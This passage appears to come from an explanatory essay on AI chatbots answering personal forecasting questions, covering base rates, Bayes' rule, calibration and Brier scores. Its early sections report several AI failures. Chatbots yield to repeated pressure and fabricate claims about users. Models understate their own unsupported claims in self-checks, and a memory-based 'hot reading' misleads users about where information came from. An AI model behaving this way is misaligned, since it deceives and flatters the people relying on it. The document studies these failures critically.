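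Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and the simulated user never accepted a good explanation. But someone who wants an ex back may well ask the same question many times, and the business owner who has his chatbot repeat a reading until he is happy with it applies the same pressure. A chatbot may change a forecast even more readily than a factual answer, because neither it nor the user can look up what is right.

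### Filling gaps with plausible details

A model may also make claims about a user that nothing the user said supports, even without any pressure. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) call this over-inference in *The Personalization Mirage*. To measure it, they built MirageBench, a test with 150 fictional users. Each user has a profile of 15 attributes, such as job, hobbies, diet and living situation, but the model sees only three statements from the user. For example, one user says he works as a software engineer at a start-up in Seattle, he went rock climbing at the weekend, and his cat knocked over his coffee.

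Twelve models carried out six tasks for each fictional user. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four categories. A grounded claim restates something the user said, for example that he enjoys climbing. A reasonable claim is one common-sense step away, as when a model infers that someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl. A stereotyped claim relies on a group the user belongs to, as when a model infers that an engineer's flat has a modern, functional design. A fabricated claim has no basis, as when a model says the user hopes to meet someone who shares his passion for adventure. Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference.

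Every model over-inferred often. The lowest rate was 35%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the highest was 49%, for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Fabricated claims were about three times as common as stereotyped ones. The task also made a large difference:

| Task | Share of claims over-inferred |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
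| Plan a weekend in a new city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |

A model can choose a gift for a climber based on what he has said, but it has no information about his home. Models writing recommendation letters invented achievements because such letters need them.

These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use. The instructions told every model to be "specific and personalized", and asking a chatbot to describe a home it has never seen invites it to imagine one. The researchers also counted claims that the task itself implied, for example that a user who wants a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. The users were fictional and had revealed only three things about themselves. A single model judged all the claims, although a human who checked 400 of them agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred. None of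 the six tasks asked for a forecast. The closest was the question about stress, which a fortune-teller might also answer. About 40% of the claims in response to that question had no support.

An over-inferred claim can still be true. "You worry about letting people down" has no support in the engineer's three statements, but it is probably true because most people do. "You live in a minimalist flat" is more specific and more likely to be wrong. MirageBench's main measure counts both as unsupported, so it can't show how many of the claims a real user would have found accurate. A user would notice a wrong claim about her own flat but might miss one about what her ex is thinking.

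Having a model check its own answer may not reliably identify unsupported claims. In MirageBench, each model sorted its own claims into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B labeled 13% of its claims as over-inferred, while the independent judge labeled 49% that way. Kimi-K2.5 labeled 58%, and the judge labeled 43%. Across the twelve models, those that labeled fewer of their own claims as over-inferred tended to have higher rates according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With only twelve models, the plausible range runs from −0.90 to slightly above zero, so the true relationship may be weaker or absent. Either way, a developer shouldn't choose a model because it reports few unsupported claims.

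Self-checks are more useful for comparing answers from a single model. Sun and colleagues took pairs of answers from the same model, one with an above-average amount of over-inference and one with less. For nine of the twelve models, the self-check reported a higher rate of over-inference for the worse answer about three quarters of the time or more. A developer could therefore use self-checks to pick out the answers that most need rewriting.

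Models also do better when asked directly what they can infer from the three statements. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. This range isn't directly comparable with the 35% to 49%, because a claim can be unsupported without being incorrect, and the lists of inferences could include facts the user had stated. But it suggests that models can often distinguish supported claims from invented ones, though they don't reliably do so while writing a dating profile or, presumably, a horoscope.

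### Stored memory and real inferences

Some of a chatbot's claims about a user are based on what the user has told it. Suppose a user mentions a knee operation in March and asks for a tarot reading in June. If the chatbot remembers past conversations, it can draw a card and speak of "a body still learning to trust itself". The user may be astonished, having forgotten that she mentioned the operation. This is close to hot reading, in which a performer presents facts learned beforehand as psychic insight. The information is accurate, but the user is misled about its source. The chatbot could use the same fact honestly by saying, "You told me in March that you'd had a knee operation."

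Models can also infer things that a user never stated. Someone who writes about taking the Abitur, the German school-leaving exam, very probably went to school in Germany. Subtler clues can be informative too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can identify an anonymous author from a single text. A correct inference can feel like mind-reading, but unlike a Barnum statement, it depends on what the person wrote. A developer can tell the two apart by giving the model another person's details and seeing whether its claims change.

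Even an accurate inference about the user may not help with a prediction. A model might correctly infer from Maya's messages that she is a nurse in her thirties from Yorkshire. That could help it choose a suitable comparison group, but the model would still have no information about what Tom intends. Even so, Maya may trust the prediction more because the model described her correctly.

A model with memory can also store its guesses about a user alongside the facts and later present those guesses as facts. In a small MirageBench trial, models updated a profile of a fictional user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and it removed almost none. It kept the label "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The totals may not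 be typical, because the trial had only two fictional users and its instructions were to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as something the user stated, something the model inferred from evidence, or something it generated without evidence.

Knowing more about a user can also make a model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message that called for some correction or resistance, with or without a profile of the fictional user who wrote it. Placing the profile just before the message raised the models' rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A previous conversation also raised the rate, even if it was with a different user, but a long analytical text lowered it slightly, so the length of the added text alone doesn't explain the effect. OpenAI said in its account of the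 GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase.

### How far the comparison with psychics goes

Some critics of AI compare chatbots to psychics and conclude that a chatbot's intelligence is an illusion. In their view, a chatbot produces text that is statistically likely to follow the user's words, and an enthusiastic user finds personal meaning in it, as a client does in a psychic's reading. The user then becomes more convinced with each exchange. They think developers created this effect by accident, because human raters can't check most facts and preference training therefore rewards answers that merely sound right.

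The account of how users convince themselves is sound and matches what Forer and Hyman found. Someone who prides herself on being hard to fool may just find cleverer reasons why a reply fits her. Enthusiasts are also more likely to keep using chatbots and to recommend them, so their testimony is weak evidence that the answers are accurate. The point about raters is also partly right, although Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy was present before preference training.

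But the conclusion about intelligence doesn't follow, and later developments have refuted it. Models now write complex working software and prove theorems that a computer can check line by line. Flattery or a vague statement that seems personal can't make a proof pass that check. The illusion is limited to questions where the user is the only judge of the answer, or where nobody can check it at the time. A model that can prove a difficult theorem still can't determine what Tom is thinking from Maya's side of the story alone.

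## Working out a forecast from base rates

When Maya asks whether Tom will come back, an assistant can look at how often people in her position got back together with an ex. An honest forecast starts from that frequency and moves away from it only for good reasons. The method is much the same for any question about a user's future. The example below uses invented numbers for an evening course.

### The procedure

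Leila is taking a year-long bookkeeping course in the evenings. In November she asks a chatbot, "Am I going to fail at this?"

1. Turn the question into an outcome with a date. "Fail" could mean dropping out, failing the exam or never finding work as a bookkeeper. Leila means dropping out, so the question becomes whether she will leave the course before the exam on 20 June. If the user's wording leaves the outcome open, the assistant should ask, or say which outcome it has assumed.

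2. Ask what decision depends on the answer. Leila must choose by Friday whether to pay for the rest of the year at once or term by term. Paying at once saves her £100 if she finishes and costs her an extra £300 if she leaves. If p is her chance of leaving, the two options break even when 100 × (1 − p) = 300 × p, which gives p = 25%. She therefore needs to know whether her chance is above or below 25%, and the difference between 8% and 12% doesn't matter. If no decision depends on the answer, the user may want reassurance more than a number.

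3. Choose a reference class. "Evening students at Leila's college" is a reasonable one. "All students" is too broad, because it includes teenagers in full-time education. The assistant should choose the class before it looks at the rates, or it may end up choosing whichever class has the most welcome rate.

4. Find the base rate. The college's records show that 10% of last year's evening students left before the exam. The rate must cover the same outcome and the same period as the question, so the share who left in the first month would be no use. The assistant should look the figure up and note who counted, when, and whom they left out. A percentage that a model produces from memory may be invented, so the assistant should present it as a guess.

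5. Adjust for the few facts known to matter. Leila missed both of the assignments due so far, which is much more common among students who leave. She also calls herself a perfectionist. That could explain her dropping out or her finishing equally well, and nobody has counted perfectionists in the two groups, so the assistant should leave it out.

6. State what would change the estimate. If Leila hands in the December assignment, her chance of leaving falls. If her employer moves her to evening shifts, it rises. The assistant should be careful about causes here, because the records show only that missed assignments and leaving go together. If a lack of time causes both, a rushed assignment will do little to keep her on the course.

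7. Decline to give a number where no usable class exists. "Is he my soulmate?" has no outcome that anyone could observe. "Will my memoir change how my family sees my grandmother?" has an outcome of sorts, but nobody has counted similar cases. A number is also useless if equally sensible classes give rates of 5% and 70%. The assistant can still say which facts would make the outcome more or less likely.

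### Adjusting the base rate

Suppose 80% of the students who leave missed both early assignments, as did 20% of those who stay. Leila needs to know what share of the students who missed both will leave. The 80% is the share of leavers who missed both, so it isn't her chance of leaving.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 100 leave and 900 stay. Of those who leave, 80 missed the assignments, as did 180 of those who stay. So 80 of the 260 students who missed the assignments leave, or about 31%. Most of the 260 are students who stay, because nine times as many students stay as leave overall.

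Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. It works with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a sign is among people who will have the outcome than among those who won't. Here it is 80/20, or 4. A base rate of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9, and multiplying by 4 gives new odds of 4/9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, which is 4/13, or 31%. For a student who handed in at least one assignment, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, or 1/4, so her odds of leaving fall to 1/36 and her probability of leaving to about 3%.

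The adjustment changes Leila's decision. On average, paying for the whole year would save her £60 at 10% but cost her about £23 at 31%, so she should pay by the term.

A sign that is equally common whether or not the predicted event happens has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the forecast. For example, a user may be excited that her ex still looks at her photos online. If half of the exes who come back do this, and so do half of those who never come back, she has learned nothing about whether he will come back.

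An assistant can multiply several likelihood ratios together only if the signs are independent within each group. If poor attendance also has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying the two gives 16 and raises Leila's chance of leaving to 64%. But students who stop attending usually stop handing in work as well, so her attendance may add very little, and her chance of leaving could still be close to 31%. A user who talks for an hour may supply twenty details that all reflect one underlying fact, and an assistant that counts each of them separately will become far too confident.

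### Rare outcomes

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen argued that a psychological test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. Many tests fail to meet this standard when the outcome is rare, even if they detect something real.

If Leila's college predicted that every student would stay, it would be correct for 900 of the 1,000. If it predicted that everyone who missed the assignments would leave and everyone else would stay, it would be correct for 80 leavers and 720 stayers, or 800 in all. The sign is informative, but using it this way makes the predictions less accurate. The table shows the same sign at three base rates.

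| Base rate | Chance of the outcome, given the sign | Correct when following the sign | Correct when always predicting the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% | 80% | 90% |
| 1% | 4% | 80% | 99% |

A "yes" becomes more likely than not only when the likelihood ratio is greater than (1 − base rate) / base rate. This threshold is 9 when the base rate is 10% and 99 when it is 1%. Few details a user could give a chatbot are 99 times as common among people who are about to become rich as among everyone else.

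Counting correct predictions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the college phones all 260 students who missed the assignments, it will reach 80 of the 100 who would otherwise leave, and an unnecessary call does little harm. This is a good reason to give Leila a probability instead of a yes or no, since 31% and 3% both mean "probably not" but justify different decisions.

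### Whether experts do better than base rates

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' judgement with a formula based on past cases. The formula did at least as well in every study, although many people would expect an expert who has got to know someone to predict better.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether they had held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

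Burgess also compared his points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time for the points, and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time for the points, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The points did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each measure, even though they gave a prediction for every man and the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

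Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In a 1989 paper in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl surveyed nearly 100 comparisons and found that the statistical method almost always equalled or beat the experts. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons. The statistical or other mechanical method was substantially more accurate than the experts in 46% of them, about equal in 48% and substantially less accurate in 6%. On average, it was about 10% more accurate. A 2006 review of 48 predictions, which Recht also cites, found that 52% favoured statistics, 38% showed no clear difference and 10% favoured the experts.

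The advantage is consistent but often small, and in about half of Grove's comparisons the two methods did about equally well. But experts did relatively worse when they had interview material to work from. A conversation with a chatbot resembles an interview, so an assistant that forms an impression of the user as she talks may be copying the weaker method. This is only an analogy, because the experts in these reviews were human.

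Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even formulas with crude weights, such as equal weights for every factor, tend to beat intuition. For an assistant, choosing the right few facts probably matters more than weighting them exactly.

Recht objects that the contest is close to rigged, because researchers score the forecasts by average accuracy. Suppose a share q of people with the same recorded facts will have the outcome, and a forecaster gives all of them the probability p. The average squared error is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Nobody can beat the group's true rate on this measure without using facts missing from the record. A parole board or a doctor may also have aims that an average doesn't capture, such as giving one person a fair hearing.

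The objection is sound, but it barely weakens the case for using base rates here. A user who asks how likely something is wants a number that would be right on average for people like her. Whether she should act on it is a separate question. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible outcomes and thought expert judgement indispensable for open-ended ones. A base rate can help answer "Will I leave the course by June?" but not "What should I do with my life?"

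Recht also warns that rates go out of date as populations change. Some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose accuracy within years. A dropout rate from ten years ago, before the college moved its lectures online, may be a poor guide to Leila's chances.

### "I am not a statistic"

A user may reply that she is a person and not an average. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this objection in 1942, in a passage that Meehl quoted. He wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport argued that the delinquent will either offend again or not, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which.

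The 80% is how confident a forecaster should be if they know only that the boy is a delinquent from a broken home. Allport was right that it isn't a fact about the boy himself. Someone who knew more might give a different number, but nobody knows all the causes. Bradford Hill, a pioneer of clinical trials, argued in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, doctors couldn't learn from their previous patients either. The objection would therefore rule out expert judgement as well as statistics.

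A forecaster should sometimes abandon the base rate. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance of his going near zero. Similarly, if a woman is eight months pregnant, the birth rate for her age group is almost useless for predicting whether she will have a baby this year.

Three things make the broken leg a good reason to override the rate. The forecaster knows about it rather than guessing it from the professor's mood. It is rare, so the 90% hardly reflects it. It also affects cinema visits so directly that the forecaster doesn't need a study to know which way to move the estimate. In Bayes' rule, a broken leg has a likelihood ratio close to zero, because it is far less common on Fridays when the professor goes to the cinema than on Fridays when he doesn't.

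Most reasons people give for being an exception are much weaker. People say "what we had was different" about exes whether or not they come back, so it is weak evidence that an ex will return. Meehl suggested testing experts who feel surer than the base rate warrants by counting how often they are right when they say so. A developer could test an assistant the same way, by recording every forecast that departed from the base rate and checking whether the departures improved its accuracy.

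### When different groups give different rates

Everyone belongs to many groups, and these may have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. There is no general rule for picking the correct group, and even the way researchers collect their data can change the answer.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the national registers, which cover everyone, 15% did. In a survey designed to represent the whole country, the figure was 22% among people whose outcome was known. When the researchers used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for part of the survey sample, the rate in that part fell to 15%. An assistant that relied on the survey's 22% would have overstated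 the chance by almost half, mainly because the people missing from the count were less likely to have had a child.

Narrower groups resemble the user more closely but contain fewer people. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) studied predictions based on 12,942 recorded facts about each child. Even if every fact had only two possible values, there would be more combinations than people who have ever lived. Matching on every fact would leave each child in a group of one, with no base rate to use.

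The trade-off appears well before that point. Suppose 600 people in a broad group of 4,000, or 15%, have an outcome. Allowing for chance variation, the true rate is between about 14% and 16%. In a narrower group of 40 people, 8 have it, or 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%, so the two groups may not differ at all. A sensible compromise is to narrow the group by the facts with the largest known effects and stop when the counts become small.

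If two defensible groups still give different rates, the assistant should show the forecast from each. Suppose 10% of evening students at Leila's college drop out, but 18% of bookkeeping students nationally do. With the same likelihood ratio of 4, her chance of leaving is 31% or 47%. Both figures are above the 25% at which her decision changes, so she should pay by the term either way. If the forecasts had been 15% and 40%, the assistant should have said that the available rates can't determine whether she should pay by the term.

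### How accurate forecasts about people's lives can be

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known test of how accurately a forecaster with good data can predict life outcomes. Its organisers had survey data on more than 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and invited researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports that 160 teams took part and that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

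The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for being laid off. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)* reports that about 21% of the families used to build the models had experienced a layoff. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a score of 0.03 means they typically differ from 21% by about 7 percentage points. Most families would then get a forecast between 14% and 28%, whatever else the researchers knew about them.

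Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the grade predictions had been wrong. They divide a forecast's error into two parts. Learning error is the gap between the forecast and the true average for people with the same recorded facts, and a better model can reduce it. Irreducible error is the variation among those people, which no model can remove without new information.

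One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his actual average was 1.75. That term he had attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small. The survey had no questions about neighbours, and it couldn't have covered the basement because Charles was surveyed at nine, before he attended school there.

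The researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Their interviews have a weakness, since families who know how things turned out can usually find a reason for it. But the examples show that some of what will decide the outcome hasn't happened yet, so an assistant shouldn't expect much from asking a user for ever more details.

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The complex models had a median advantage of only 0.01 over a model that used a single fact.

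Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with scores of up to 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. A prediction of height from only the child's sex and height at age nine matched the best model almost exactly. Measures that combined several questions were also somewhat more predictable than single-question measures, with a median score of 0.06 compared with 0.02. An assistant can probably say more about whether someone will be generally short of money than about whether she will miss a particular payment.

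These results come from one survey, and the researchers had to predict six years ahead. A user who asks about the next three months can supply much more recent information, so the forecast may be better. Asking what she intends to do may also help. In the Dutch contest, a model that used only people's stated plans to have children beat 62% of the models that teams built from the survey data.

Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and failed contraception in an artificial population where births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a model identifies everyone who has a child and no one else. Even a model given people's age, partnership and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for people like those in the survey. The best real model scored 0.76.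 It missed a third of the people who had a child, but 91% of the people it picked out did have one.

### Forecasts by language models

Language models can extract some extra information from life histories. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on the lives of about 65,000 Germans, written out as dated lists of events. Given a history that stopped at a random point, the model correctly predicted the next type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard statistical method. It predicted both the type of event and the person's age at the time correctly in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost.

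The improvement in timing is substantial, but the test is easier than a typical user's question. The model is given the information that some event comes next, and some events follow almost automatically, as when the end of military service follows its start. When the researchers named a future event and asked when it would happen, the model's predictions were off by 4.2 years on average, which is too large an error to give a good answer to a question like "When will I get married?"

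Other results are less favourable. In the Dutch contest, a language model trained on life histories and another model designed for sequences of life events both had an F1 score of 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the 0.59 of an established method that combines many decision trees. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) found that language models could make effective use of Swedish records converted into text, but predicting whether people will move house is a narrow task.

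All these models learned from thousands of recorded lives, whereas an ordinary chatbot has only its general training and what the user types. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested language models under similar conditions, giving them no examples from the data in question. The models' accuracy varied greatly from task to task, even within one dataset. Their stated probabilities were more informative on tasks where they did well, but a user can't tell whether her question is one of those.

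*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a simple table that predicts a person's survey answers from demographic facts. On an American survey the table was right 58.9% of the time, and none of the models beat it. On an international survey of values, all four did between 14 and 22 percentage points worse than the table when asked for a single answer. Survey answers aren't life events, and some of the models were small. But if an assistant can look up a measured rate for people like the user, it should start from that rather than its own impression of her.

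## Stating the forecast and its uncertainty

Vague wording can make a sound estimate useless. "You have a real chance" could mean 15% to one reader and 60% to another, and nobody could check afterwards whether it was right. An assistant should name the outcome and a date, give a probability, say which group of people the probability comes from, and mention the main thing it doesn't know.

### Writing a forecast that can be wrong

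Daniel has applied for promotion and asks a chatbot whether he will get it. It might reply, "A change is coming at work, and people are starting to see what you bring. Trust the timing." If he gets the job, the reply will seem right. If he doesn't, a new colleague or a reorganisation can count as the change, and "trust the timing" can mean that his promotion will come later.

Suppose Daniel's company publishes its promotion figures. An honest answer, with numbers invented for this example, would be: "You probably won't be promoted by 31 March. Over the past three years, 12 of the 60 people at your grade who applied for promotion got it, so I'd put your chance at about 20%. I don't know how many posts are open this year, and that could change the estimate a lot."

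The forecast now specifies a promotion, because almost any year at work brings "a change". It also gives Daniel a date, because without one "you will be promoted" can't be proved wrong until he retires. People who test forecasters also name in advance the source that will settle the question. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a question about whether the first estimate of British economic growth for a given quarter will exceed 0.6%, to be settled by a specific release from the Office for National Statistics. For Daniel's promotion, a letter from his employer will settle it. A vaguer outcome, such as getting on better with his manager, needs an agreed sign that it has happened before anyone can forecast it.

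If the assistant names the group, Daniel knows what the 20% is a percentage of. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. It means that rain falls on about 3 in 10 days like tomorrow, but New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

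An assistant should mention the unknown that could change the forecast most, preferably one the user can look into. Daniel, for example, can ask how many posts are open. If the assistant listed ten unknowns, he might overlook that one.

A range can show how rough the estimate is. With only 60 past applicants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%, so the assistant might add "somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 3". It should still give the 20%, or Daniel may choose the end of the range he prefers. If he asks for a quantity, such as how many weeks he will wait for a decision, the range is the forecast. The assistant should give a probability with it, such as 80%, and about 80% of its 80% ranges should contain the true number.

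### Words, frequencies and relative risks

Many assistants would write "unlikely" or "possible" instead of a number, but people disagree about what such words mean. They disagree most about "possible", which some people in studies took to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

Language models rank these words in roughly the same order as people do, but tend to give them somewhat higher numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give each of eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100, then compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models closely matched people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the other words. For "possible" they averaged about 51, compared with about 37 for people. A reader may therefore take a model's "possible" to mean a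 lower probability than the model would give it. However, the experiment tested words on their own, and a model may use them differently when it writes a forecast for Daniel.

The researchers also gave each model a probability, asked for a word to express it, and later asked the same model what probability that word meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. With those models, even a developer who knew the intended probability couldn't rely on the word to convey it.

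Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether expressions such as "likely" reveal when a model is likely to be wrong. They compiled the numbers people attach to 115 expressions and used them to measure the confidence expressed in models' answers. The expressions separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 7 of 8 tests. With GPT-4o, an older model, they did worse than chance on school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave each expression a new number based on how often answers containing it were correct, which made the expressions more informative. A developer could do something similar with forecasts. If 60% of the events an assistant calls "likely" happen, then "likely" means 60% when that assistant uses it.

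The simplest remedy is to give the number alongside the word, as in "probably not, about 20%". Counts are often clearer still, because a user who reads "12 of the 60 people who applied" can see which group the figure describes and how small it is. Counts also help people combine a base rate with a sign, for example to work out how many students who miss their assignments will leave a course. When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage set problems of this kind in 1995, people reasoned correctly about one time in six with percentages and nearly half the time with counts. An assistant comparing two options should use the same total for both, because "20 in 100 against 15 in 100" is easier to read than "1 in 5 against 3 in 20".

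Comparisons can also mislead when they leave out the starting point. In 1995 British women learned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. Doubling was the relative change, while the absolute risk had gone from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. If a chatbot tells Daniel that a management course doubles people's chance of promotion, he needs to know whether that chance goes from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. The assistant should give both absolute figures, and can then leave out "doubles".

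### Scoring forecasts

A clear forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains that 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

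Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the forecaster is calibrated, 70% of these events happen, and the average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the forecaster had said 90% for the same events, the average would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

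Discrimination, a forecast's ability to give different probabilities to people who will have different outcomes, also improves its Brier score. A forecast can be calibrated without it. At Leila's college, for example, 80 of the 260 students who missed both early assignments leave, as do 20 of the other 740. The table compares three ways of forecasting who will leave.

| Forecast | Missed both assignments | Everyone else | Brier score |
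|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everyone | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Base rate adjusted for the assignments | 31% | 3% | 0.075 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 3% | 0.138 |

The first forecast is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the students do leave, but it has no discrimination, so Leila, who missed both assignments, would get the same answer as the best student in the class. The adjusted forecast is calibrated and separates the two groups. The overconfident one separates them just as well, but it scores worse than giving everyone the base rate. It could also lead to bad decisions. A student who should give up her place only if her chance of leaving is above 50% would wrongly give it up if told 80%.

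A Brier score, like a count of correct predictions, is informative only when compared with the score from giving the base rate as the forecast on the same questions. If 1% of people will have an outcome, telling everyone "1%" scores about 0.01.

### Whether a model's stated confidence is reliable

Most evidence on models' stated confidence comes from questions that already have answers. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 leading models how sure they were of their answers and calculated Brier scores. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several models were reasonably accurate but scored worse than the benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline.

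An overconfident model can easily score worse than random guessing, even if it is usually right. On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and says "25%" each time scores about 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time but always says "99%" scores 0.29. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

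A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated accuracy from this activity and adjusted the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration in every model it evaluated. A user can't make this adjustment by asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

Models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. This matters for forecasts because a base rate is a fact that a model may try to recall. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, with the rest being partial answers or none. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates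 of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its overall score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer correctly (58%) but also gets fewer wrong (about 5%), and it leaves about 37% without a full answer.

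### Public events and private lives

AI systems have become excellent at forecasting public events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round in which the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

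Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a weakness. A more recent comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) largely answers this objection. Ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie, whereas the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 comparison still finished above every individual bot.

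Good Judgment also objected that ForecastBench showed models the market prices for some questions, and this objection matters more for Daniel. Those questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts followed the prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) compared entrants with the prices they had received and found none that reliably did better. A market price pools what many well-informed people know, but nobody is betting on Daniel's promotion, so an assistant has no such price to start from.

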